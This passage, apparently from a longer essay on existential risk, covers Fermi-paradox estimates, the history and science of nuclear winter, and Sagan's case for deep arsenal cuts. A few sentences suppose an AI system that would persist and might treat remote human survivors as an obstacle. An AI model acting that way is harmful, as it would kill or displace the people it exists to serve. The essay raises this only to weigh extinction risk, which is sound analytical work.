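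| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of suitable planets with life | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in the survey | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
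| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

The silence drastically lowers the estimate of how often life arises but barely changes the estimate of L, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable. This is because learning that a product is small mainly lowers the estimate of its most uncertain factor. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival.

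The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends partly on how they set up the calculation. The formula for the last row divides the number of civilisations by L, which leaves the rate at which new ones arise. The absence of settlers therefore could not have changed the estimate of L. A filter ahead of us would have to show up elsewhere, such as in the fraction of civilisations that become detectable, which they allowed to vary only between 1% and 100%. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain.

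As a rough calculation, suppose you give a 10% chance that practically every civilisation at our stage fails to expand. The silence rules out the possibility that life is common and expansion is easy. If you also give a 50% chance, close to the 52% above, that the earlier steps are hard enough to leave the Galaxy otherwise empty, the silence raises your 10% to about 18%. If you are instead 99% sure that the earlier steps are easy, it raises your 10% to about 92%. Hanson's alarm is therefore justified for anyone confident that life and intelligence arise easily, while for anyone else the silence is a mild warning.

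That confidence is still common. In his 2025 paper, Bertolami assumes that each step from planets to intelligent life has at least a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened. This is the kind of narrow range that Sandberg and his colleagues criticise, and the reported signs of life on one distant planet would not justify it for the later steps.

None of this makes AI any safer. In a later set of answers to readers, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg warned that a filter in the past "does not imply our safety". If the Galaxy is empty because life almost never begins, no other civilisation in it has built a superintelligent machine, so the silent sky gives us no evidence about what happens to civilisations that build one.

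## Nuclear winter as a scientific claim, from 1982 to now

The astronomers could only guess what ends a civilisation, but from 1982 atmospheric scientists could study one possible cause, nuclear war, in more detail. They could estimate how much fuel a city contains and how well its smoke blocks sunlight, and then calculate what a war would do to the weather. This work produced two claims that people have often confused. The climate claim is that smoke from burning cities would cool and darken much of the Earth. The extinction claim is that nobody would survive. Scientists have calculated, criticised and recalculated the climate claim for more than forty years. Far fewer people have examined the extinction claim, which began as a few sentences in one paper.

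### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear explosions do not cool the planet by themselves. Before 1963 the nuclear powers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT) without any detectable effect on the climate. As Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained, the tests took place over many years, above deserts, coral atolls and tundra, and set no fires. In the theory of nuclear winter the fires do most of the damage:

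1. Explosions set cities alight. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by the five TTAPS authors, estimated that a single 400-kiloton warhead could burn up to 300 to 500 square kilometres.
2. The fires produce soot, the black part of smoke. About 1% of the mass of burning wood becomes soot, and about 8% of burning plastic.
3. Hot air carries the soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 10 to 15 kilometres, has almost no rain, and soot can stay there for years.
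4. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it. The warm air rises and takes the soot with it, so smoke that starts just below the stratosphere can end up inside it.
5. The soot absorbs sunlight high above the ground but lets most of the Earth's own heat escape to space, the reverse of the greenhouse effect. Land cools within days. The oceans store much more heat and cool by only a few degrees.
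6. Harvests fail because of frost, darkness and drought. Rainfall declines because a colder surface evaporates less water.

The amount of light lost comes down to a short calculation. Turco and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would burn about 5 billion tonnes of fuel and produce 105 million tonnes of soot. Rain would remove a fifth of it at once, leaving 84 million tonnes. A gram of soot absorbs as much light as a black sheet of about 7 square metres. If the soot spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, its optical depth (a measure of how much light it absorbs) is

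τ = (7 m²/g × 8.4 × 10¹³ g) / (2.55 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2.3

The fraction of overhead sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), or about 10%. Because the relation is exponential, each added tonne of smoke blocks less light than the one before. About 36 million tonnes would block 63% of the light, and the next 36 million only another 23%. Turco and colleagues got optical depths from 0.24 to 10.4 by varying their assumptions. The ground would lose about a third of its sunlight at the low end and nearly all of it at the high end.

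### Crutzen and Birks, then TTAPS

People had known for decades that smoke from forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles away. According to Physics Today, a 1950 fire in western Canada lowered temperatures in Washington, D.C. by several degrees, and some studies in the 1960s loosely mentioned a similar danger from nuclear war. Nobody calculated the effect until 1982. According to AIP's history of climate science, Crutzen had recently been collecting smoke samples in Brazil when he reviewed a 1975 National Academy report on nuclear war and noticed that it concentrated on dust. He and Birks estimated in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* that fires in cities, forests and oilfields would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%. They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

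The TTAPS team already had computer models of volcanic dust, and Sagan's interest had grown out of studying the atmosphere of Mars. Richard Turco came up with the name, according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. The TTAPS paper, *Nuclear winter*, reported that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

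The climate model was one-dimensional. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with many layers but no winds or geography, and used the average sunlight of a whole year. The team calculated land and ocean separately. They ran about 50 cases, of which Sagan presented five to the readers of *Foreign Affairs*:

| War | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Source of smoke or dust |
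|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Burning cities and suburbs, and dust |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | Dust, with no fires at all |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Burning city centres |
| Military targets only, "severe" | 5,000 | 700 | 0% | Six times as much fine dust per megaton, with no fires |
| Full war, "severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Burning city centres, and the larger amount of dust |

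Even the mildest of these lowered land temperatures by about 10°C for a time, roughly the difference between an ice age and the present. The biggest surprise was that the 100-megaton attack on cities, which used less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenals, darkened the hemisphere about as much as the 5,000-megaton war. Sagan inferred a rough threshold for severe effects at a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 million tonnes of smoke.

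That surprise depended partly on an assumption, given in a table note, that 3.3% of what burned in city centres rose as smoke in the 100-megaton war, compared with 1.1% in the baseline war. At the higher rate, each of the 1,000 warheads would have to burn about 30 square kilometres of city centre to reach the threshold, and at the lower rate about 90. The team considered both rates plausible, so the result showed that a small war might cause a nuclear winter, but it was weaker evidence that one would.

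Sagan acknowledged the model's main weakness, which was that it had no winds. It therefore could not show smoke moving to new places or weather systems washing it out, and it could not properly account for the warmth of the oceans. Preliminary estimates suggested that these effects might reduce the cooling by about 30%, turning a drop of 40°C into one of 30°C. Sagan left out this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that might have made the cold last longer, such as the dryness of the upper air.

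### Models with winds and oceans

In Moscow in 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre became the first to simulate nuclear winter with a three-dimensional climate model. The model was coarse, with grid boxes more than a thousand kilometres across, but it included continents, oceans and winds. Like earlier work, it showed severe cooling over land. The heated smoke also disrupted normal atmospheric circulation in ways that would carry the smoke into the Southern Hemisphere. Sagan thanked Aleksandrov and other Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations".

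Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's confirmation was independent for step 5 of the mechanism, the climate's response to smoke, but hardly at all for steps 1 to 3, because they took the quantity of smoke largely from American scenarios. Aleksandrov disappeared during a visit to Madrid in 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

In the United States, Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson reported similar results the following year in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*. They modelled smoke of optical depth three filling the lower atmosphere over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks, and found that temperatures in the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days, in any season. Schneider and Thompson soon became the theory's best-known critics.

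### "Cannot be excluded": the extinction claim

Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 other scientists made the extinction claim in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (1983), a companion to the TTAPS paper in the same issue of *Science*. They wrote that cold, darkness and radiation after a large-scale war could destroy the biological systems that support civilisation, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. If the Southern Hemisphere were affected too, the disruption could be global. The human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below", and extinction "cannot be excluded".

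The journal piece *Message of the Late President Andropov to IPPNW* quotes a longer passage that makes stronger claims about the steps before extinction. According to the passage, after perhaps two billion direct casualties, there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. In almost any realistic war between the superpowers, environmental changes would probably cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. It was only "in that event" that the scientists could not exclude human extinction.

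Human extinction therefore required a very large war, a large amount of smoke spreading south, and damage to other species on the scale of the dinosaur extinction. Even then, the cold was not expected to kill the last people directly. In *The Cold and the Dark*, Ehrlich described scattered survivors who might fail to rebuild their numbers and die out over decades or centuries. He and his colleagues did not calculate how many people would survive the first year or how much food they would need, so they could not estimate the probability of extinction.

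The statement that human extinction "cannot be excluded" would be true whether the risk was one in five or one in a million, so nobody could check or correct it. The TTAPS temperatures had faults, but other modellers could check and correct them, and within three years some did. Specialists who now give a percentage for the risk of extinction by AI make a claim that is easier to dispute, though the percentage may be a personal judgement with no calculation behind it.

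### The 1986 revision and the reply

Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that followed TTAPS and lasted for the rest of the decade. The most influential criticism came from Thompson and Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In the summer of 1986 they published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had set out his policy conclusions.

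Thompson and Schneider's three-dimensional model included winds, seasons, oceans and the removal of smoke by rain. They found that summer temperatures over land in the northern mid-latitudes would fall by roughly 10 to 15°C on average, closer to autumn than winter conditions, for weeks rather than many months. The cooling would be much smaller if the war happened in winter. They concluded that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original theory now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They rejected human extinction and the most extreme cold, but still saw a danger to food supplies. Sagan had reported in 1983 that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States, so the revised cooling could still ruin a summer's harvest.

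Their assumption about the smoke's starting height mattered especially, because rain removes low smoke quickly. They put the smoke between the ground and 7 kilometres, with half of it below 2.8 kilometres. These were the lowest starting heights that Turco and colleagues compared in 1990. In later simulations, 25 to 40% of the smoke stayed out of reach of rain when it started at these heights, and up to 60% when it started higher.

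The TTAPS authors' fullest reply was their 1990 review. Research since 1983 had changed many of their numbers, they wrote, but the changes roughly cancelled out:

| Quantity | TTAPS, 1983 | Turco and colleagues, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel available, such as construction timber | Two to three times the later figure | Lower |
| Share of burned city fuel that becomes soot | About 0.5% | About 2% |
| Share of smoke that rain removes at once | 25 to 50% | 10 to 25% |
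| Average cooling of land | 10 to 25°C | 10 to 20°C in midsummer |

Richard Small and Brett Bush found in 1985 that fires around rural targets would produce far less smoke than earlier studies had assumed. In the 1990 estimate, forests and other vegetation supplied less than half a per cent of the soot.

The claim that the predicted cooling had hardly changed is fair in one respect. The model's land began at an average of 13°C, so the predicted −15 to −25°C meant a drop of 28 to 38°C. The model assumed a planet made entirely of land, and the team halved such drops to allow for the oceans, which gives 14 to 19°C. But the headline figure in 1983 was the uncorrected temperature, so a reader who remembered −25°C could reasonably conclude in 1990 that the team had retreated.

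The 1990 review also reports how the newer simulations responded to different amounts of smoke. For a July war, smoke with an optical depth of 0.3 cooled northern mid-latitude land by about 5°C, a depth of 1 by 13°C and a depth of 3 by 22°C. Rainfall over the same land fell by about 75% in all three cases. So the revision narrowed the range of plausible cooling, but drought could ruin harvests even where the cooling was modest.

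### The oil fires of 1991

The Gulf War provided a partial test. In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and crews did not cap the last one until November. Sagan had warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia, but this did not happen.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke of the University of Washington flew through the smoke and measured it. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, leaving them dark at noon. But the fires produced less smoke than expected, the smoke was less black, it did not rise high, and rain and wind removed it quickly. Sagan admitted in *The Demon-Haunted World* that his prediction had been wrong.

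His mistake damaged the theory's reputation more than the physics justified. The wells gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day when Hobbs and Radke measured them. At that rate the total would have been under a million tonnes, less than 1% of the soot in the 1990 estimate, released over nine months instead of a few days. Separate wells in a desert also heat the air much less than a burning city, so they are a poor test of how high a firestorm would carry its smoke. The fires did confirm that sooty smoke darkens and cools the ground beneath it. They also showed that a forecast can fail at step 3 even if the later steps are right.

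Wildfires have provided better evidence for step 4. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and rose to 23 kilometres within two months as sunlight heated it. Robock's *Nuclear winter* (2010) lists other partial tests, including volcanic eruptions, dust storms on Mars, and the cooling of the ground at night and in winter, but only a nuclear war could test the whole theory.

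### Smaller wars and longer winters

Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, returned to the question in 2007 with Luke Oman, Stenchikov and others. Their modern climate model included the ocean and the whole stratosphere, and they could run it for ten years. Models in the 1980s had seldom simulated more than one year.

Newer simulations of a war in which India and Pakistan each used fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs started with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. The simulated world cooled by about 1.25°C and was still about half a degree colder than normal after a decade. Simulations of a war between the United States and Russia started with 150 million tonnes. Average global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C and were still 4°C below normal ten years later. The cooling lasted because sunlight lifted the soot so high that it took years to come down. The "nuclear autumn"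 that Thompson and Schneider described in 1986 lasted only weeks, partly because their smoke started too low to escape the rain. The newer results depend just as heavily on the assumption that the smoke starts high.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged this assumption in 2018 by simulating the explosion and the fire in detail before passing the results to a climate model. When they gave the model the same 5 million tonnes of soot at the same height as Robock had, they got much the same cooling. But their simulated fires produced only 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. The climate effects were much smaller and mostly disappeared within five years.

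The disagreement is thus mostly about how cities burn rather than how the climate responds to soot. Reisner's team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta. Robock, Brian Toon (who co-wrote the TTAPS paper) and Charles Bardeen objected that a South Asian city centre holds much more fuel per square metre, and that 40 minutes of simulated burning was too short. Reisner's team replied that extra fuel makes little difference if the fire then runs short of oxygen. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that dense fuel sent soot high enough to cool the climate and sparse fuel did not. Moisture may matter too, because water vapour condensing in a plume releases heat that drives the plume higher, an effect that simple fire models leave out.

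If the soot does reach the stratosphere, famine would probably kill many more people than the bombs. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues ran crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot, then counted how many people would be without food after two years if international trade stopped:

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
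| 16 | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that the soot reaches high altitude, so anyone persuaded by Reisner should discount them heavily. They also assume, optimistically, that people share food to keep as many alive as possible and, pessimistically, that they find little new food.

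### The National Academies and the results of 2026

The US Congress asked the National Academies to settle what they could about nuclear winter. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traced the effects from the explosions to the economy and identified what is uncertain at each stage. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate deaths. It found the largest uncertainties at the beginning and end of this sequence, in the fires and their smoke and in how people and economies would react. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the scientists as still divided.

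The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars too big for present arsenals. A 1985 study by the Academies' research council had assumed 25,100 detonations. The 2025 committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, three with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and one with a single detonation. It noted that a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest scenario has fewer than half the warheads in Xia's worst case. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce about 70 million tonnes, but the true figure could be higher because the first warheads might hit the cities with the most to burn.

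The committee wrote that uncertainty accumulates at every step of the chain. Most of these steps are quantities that may turn out larger or smaller than the best guess, whereas the premises of the AI extinction argument are simply true or false. An error about soot could mean that the winter would be mild, as in Reisner's simulations, or worse than anyone has predicted. Wide uncertainty is therefore a reason to doubt any particular death toll, but it does not make a catastrophe much less likely.

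New results in 2026 have mostly concerned the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports on work that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in May. It suggests that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia under the 5-million-tonne and 150-million-tonne scenarios. Even the regional war would cause thousands of these deaths, some as much as a century later, though famine would kill far more people. More ultraviolet light could also harm crops and plankton, which would matter more than the skin cancer.

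In October 2026 Toon gave a lecture on nuclear winter at Stanford University. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, although doing so would help settle how much soot cities produce. No US federal agency has started the research programme that the Academies recommended. A United Nations scientific panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

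### Mass death and extinction

Present evidence suggests that a large nuclear war could kill billions of people, most of them by starvation, but would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Xia's worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, leaves roughly a billion people with food. Many of them live in the Southern Hemisphere, where Sagan had already suggested in 1983 that Argentina, Australia and South Africa might keep some agriculture. The 1990 review estimated that Australia would cool by 2 to 4°C in the long term and get about half its usual rain, which would be disastrous for farmers but would not end farming there.

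Radioactive fallout is also unlikely to cause extinction, although it kills the last people on Earth in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*. SCOPE's international study *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* concluded in the 1980s that fallout would kill many people downwind of the targets, but that global fallout would be too weak to cause widespread deaths.

The few estimates of the remaining risk are judgements rather than model results. In a 2012 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, Oman put the chance of human extinction after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. He gave this low estimate even though he had helped calculate how cold such a war would make the world. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war within the next century at about one in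 1,000. His figure covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Toon is more reluctant to rule out extinction. He notes that estimates of the dead range from no one to everyone, and compares the smoke with the more extreme darkness that followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, when about 75% of known species died out. But humans, unlike most animals, live on every continent, eat almost anything, store food and can fish, and a few thousand survivors in one place might be enough to continue the species. The strongest argument on Toon's side is that climate and crop models leave out disease, further wars and the breakdown of order, which could leave far fewer survivors than the food supply allows.

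This also limits what nuclear winter can tell us about extinction by AI. The main reason to expect survivors of a nuclear winter is that most of the soot falls out of the sky within a decade or so, and people in a remote place with enough food could outlast it. That reason does not apply to an AI system that met all five premises of the extinction argument, because the system would not go away after ten years and might treat remote survivors as an obstacle or use the land they lived on. On the other hand, scientists have a physical chain of causes for nuclear winter and can measure parts of it in burning forests and laboratories, while premises 4 and 5 concern systems that nobody has yet built.

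## Acting on an uncertain catastrophe: Sagan's policy argument and its AI counterpart

In late 1983, without waiting for better models, Sagan urged the nuclear powers to scrap more than 90% of their strategic warheads. His evidence was a one-dimensional calculation of the climate effects of a few dozen hypothetical wars. His article in *Foreign Affairs* explains why governments should act on a danger that nobody can test. People who want to halt the development of advanced AI have to make a similar case, and some steps in Sagan's argument support it better than others.

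### The argument for deep cuts

In outline, Sagan reasoned as follows:

1. A large nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe that would destroy civilisation and might end the human species.
2. Apocalyptic predictions need stronger evidence than other claims, because more depends on them. Several teams had supported the main result.
3. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, "at least not more than once".
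4. Extinction is irreversible. When so much is at stake and the chance of the worst outcome is not extremely small, governments should plan for it.
5. Cold and darkness would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back, so nobody could win by striking first on a large scale.
6. No promise or mechanical safeguard can guarantee that the weapons will never go off.
7. The catastrophe would take very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, and a smaller number would still deter an attack.
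8. The nuclear powers should therefore bring the world's arsenals below that threshold.

Sagan believed that he had met his own standard of evidence. Almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, others had confirmed them with half a dozen calculations, and he saw no significant disagreement about the conclusions. That agreement lasted less than three years. He had also left a known correction out of his temperature estimates as a margin of safety. Caution belongs in step 4, where governments decide how to respond to an uncertain estimate, rather than in the estimate.

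Sagan based his claim about the attacker on a count of targets. A convincing first strike on the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to cross the threshold even without retaliation. The attacker might have ten days of victory before the wind carried the smoke to its own territory. The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* quoted a lecture in which he said that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger" for retribution to follow.

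This automatic punishment is in tension with his conclusion. If the superpowers cut their arsenals below the threshold, a first strike would no longer bring nuclear winter on the attacker, and it would be easier to carry out because there would be fewer targets. Sagan recognised the second problem and proposed that each side keep a force that no first strike could destroy, such as missile submarines. Deterrence would then depend on retaliation again, as it had before anyone knew about nuclear winter. The cuts would add protection against accidents, madness and miscalculation, because even if a mistake led to war, the remaining weapons would be too few to cause a nuclear winter.

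The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so even a 90% cut would have left 1,800, still within Sagan's range for the threshold. He added that prudent governments should assume a threshold below the bottom of that range. Limiting all the nuclear powers together to fewer than 500 warheads would have meant a cut of more than 97%.

He also considered ways of avoiding a nuclear winter without deep cuts, and rejected them:

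| Alternative | Sagan's objection |
|---|---|
| A treaty against aiming at cities | Inspectors could check a missile's target, but an hour after they left its owners could change it back |
| Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding and raise little smoke | They would be ideal for a first strike, and the older weapons would remain during a long changeover |
| Missile defence | Optimists expected 5 to 30% of warheads to get through, and 5% of 18,000 is 900 |
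| Shelters | Most families could not afford them, and people would emerge to ruined farmland |

### Russian roulette

People often remember Sagan's case for its comparison with a loaded revolver, which is not in the *Foreign Affairs* article. Stephen Schneider, the climate modeller, used the comparison in testimony to Congress in March 1985, and Sagan repeated it in a talk that September. In the published version, Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, described a revolver with six chambers and an unknown number of cartridges, probably more than zero. Would you act very differently if you knew that one chamber was loaded, rather than five? A year after his testimony, Schneider co-wrote the paper that scaled the cooling down to a nuclear autumn. This did not contradict his earlier argument, since he could lower his estimate of the danger and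 still advise against taking the risk.

The comparison with Russian roulette suits the decision to start a nuclear war, because the player stands to gain nothing worth having and the exact odds hardly matter. It suits the decision to own nuclear weapons less well, because governments kept them in the belief that they prevented war. Suppose the chance of a major war is 1% a year and half of such wars would cause a nuclear winter, which makes the risk of winter 0.5% a year. If smaller arsenals reduced the share of wars that caused a winter from 50% to 5%, war would have to become more than ten times as likely before the cuts raised the risk of winter. But each war could still kill millions of people even without a winter, so someone who thought that small arsenals made war much more likely could reasonably oppose the cuts.

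Other critics wanted to leave nuclear winter out of policy until scientists were sure of it. Sagan replied that the same people planned for the worst from the Soviet Union but for the best from the climate. He was right that this was inconsistent, but planning for the worst does not by itself settle what a government should do, because the worst could come from its own weapons or from a rival that keeps more of them.

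Sagan also recalled the eruption of Mount Pelée on Martinique in 1902, when officials dismissed clear warnings and some 26,000 people died. In 1976, on the nearby island of Guadeloupe, the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people from the area around another volcano for months, and no major eruption came. The evacuation was still defensible, but residents who had lost a season's income resented it. Warnings of rare disasters will usually look like false alarms, even when the people who give them are right about the odds.

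### Objections to the threshold

Sagan described the threshold as very rough, but the word "threshold" suggests a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe arsenals. Later simulations show damage that grows steadily with the amount of smoke. By Xia's figures, even a hundred small bombs could cause a famine, so an arsenal of 500 warheads would not be safe either, but Reisner's lower smoke estimates would put the danger point much higher. Because these estimates differ so much, a government that accepted Sagan's principle would still not know how far to cut its arsenal.

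The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to the policy rather than the physics. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic* summarises his 1985 article in *Foreign Affairs*. If American leaders believed in nuclear winter and Soviet leaders did not, he argued, only the Americans would hold back. If Soviet leaders believed in it too, they could attack airfields and troops with small, accurate weapons that raised little smoke. An American president whose only reply was to burn Soviet cities would then have to choose between surrender and suicide. He wanted the United States to have small, accurate weapons of its own, many of them non-nuclear.

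The physicist Freeman Dyson dreaded the same development, predicting that military planners would respond to nuclear winter by trying to make nuclear war "safe" again. Sagan had foreseen this too, which is why he called burrowing warheads provocative. But once he had said that the climate would survive below a certain level, other people could treat anything below that level as permissible. In February 1984 the Crimson article was already recommending small battlefield weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe without risking nuclear winter.

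The worry was still current in May 2026, when the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ran a feature called *Nuclear winter*. Its editors asked experts whether research on limited wars makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and whether a war could reliably stay below the threshold, given the risk of escalation.

Almost everyone in the nuclear winter debate seems to have found support in the theory for an opinion they already held. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the debate, describes hawks using the theory to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence, and doves using it to argue for arms control or disarmament.

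### The public campaign of 1983

Sagan took the findings to the public before the scientific papers appeared. His *Parade* article came out at the end of October 1983, and at a press conference in Washington on Halloween he said he wished the findings were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. The two papers were published in *Science* on 23 December. They were already in press when Sagan wrote about them, and many scientists had seen the results in April. But most other experts could not check the calculations while the public was forming its opinion.

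According to the historian William Knoblauch (2014), Sagan worked with a public relations firm for the campaign, toured college campuses and oversaw television material. In November he joined the panel that ABC broadcast after *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and warned tens of millions of viewers about nuclear winter. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an online history, even says that the scientists did the work mainly for public consumption.

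The popular version was also less careful than the technical one in places. In *The Nuclear Winter*, published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) gave the yield of a more or less typical strategic warhead as 2 megatons. In *Foreign Affairs* he put a typical thermonuclear weapon at half a megaton, which is close to the average implied by his totals there of 10,000 megatons in 18,000 warheads. The larger figure did not enter the climate calculations, but it made each weapon sound four times as powerful as it was.

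The historian Lawrence Badash (2009), summarising his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, writes that managers at NASA's Ames Research Center let their scientists study nuclear winter but cautioned them not to talk about nuclear war, and that Sagan's skill with the media worried the managers most. The Department of Defense, which had more reason to dislike the results, quietly paid for much of the research.

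Once other models gave milder results, the early publicity became a liability. Michael MacCracken, who ran one of the first global models, told Retro Report that his group found a climatic effect but nothing like the one Sagan described. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post by Russell Seitz, a long-standing critic of nuclear winter, quotes the MIT professors George Rathjens and Kerry Emanuel on the damage to scientific credibility. Seitz is not a careful guide to the science. He contrasts Sagan's darkness at noon with the much brighter skies in Robock's simulations, but Sagan was describing a war between superpowers, while Robock was simulating one between India and Pakistan.

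Historians disagree about how much the publicity was to blame. Paul Rubinson observes that Sagan's biographers treat the campaign as an embarrassing episode in a fine career, and he thinks Sagan gave too much of his time to scientists and officials and too little to the public. Knoblauch disagrees, because the public effort was large. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway place more emphasis on the opposition, which they see as part of an organised attack on inconvenient science that ran from tobacco to climate change. Matthias Dörries argued in a 2011 article that the dispute also shaped later research on man-made climate change, and that the five TTAPS scientists were less united than they looked.

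Johns Hopkins APL gives the end of the Cold War as the main reason official interest faded, and also lists impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science and politics. The Cold War's end would have drawn attention away from the subject even if Sagan had never written for *Parade*.

### What the leaders did

Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon conceded that the effect was possible but concluded that it only strengthened the case for the existing policy of preventing nuclear war by deterrence. It warned against relaxing in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Moscow, since nobody in Washington could know what Soviet leaders believed.

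In a February 1985 interview quoted in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023), President Ronald Reagan recalled a summer in the 1800s when snow fell after a volcanic eruption, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." But he also used it to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. He had announced that plan in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's article in *Parade*, so nuclear winter gave him a new reason for a policy he already had.

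Soviet officials endorsed the nuclear winter theory in public. American intelligence analysts thought they were using it as propaganda, and the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that there was no sign it had changed Soviet strategy or civil defence. But Rubinson found in private archives that independent peace activists in Moscow used the theory against their own government, which preferred not to discuss it at home. The activist Vladimir Brodsky publicised it at demonstrations and went to prison for "aggravated hooliganism". He was still there when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a joint Soviet-American group, won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize.

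The best evidence that nuclear winter research influenced national leaders comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock and his colleagues conclude from this and Reagan's remark that the theory helped to end the arms race. Robock and Xia repeated the claim in Physics Today (2026), linking it to the 1985 Geneva declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

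These are claims by scientists about the importance of their own field, and Gorbachev was speaking about fifteen years after the event. His words show that he knew of the theory and thought it mattered, but not that he would have kept more missiles without it, since the Soviet economy gave him a strong reason to cut military spending anyway. Badash concludes that nuclear winter had little effect on policy, and Johns Hopkins APL finds "no definitive evidence" of a significant effect on arms reductions. The record seems to best fit Rubinson's view that the theory was one influence among several, and stronger in Moscow than in Washington.

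Nobody adopted Sagan's threshold. The world's arsenals would have fallen below it by 2000 under the steepest schedule of reductions he compared. In 2023 the nuclear powers still had more than 12,000 weapons, of which about 4,000 were deployed, at least twice his threshold.

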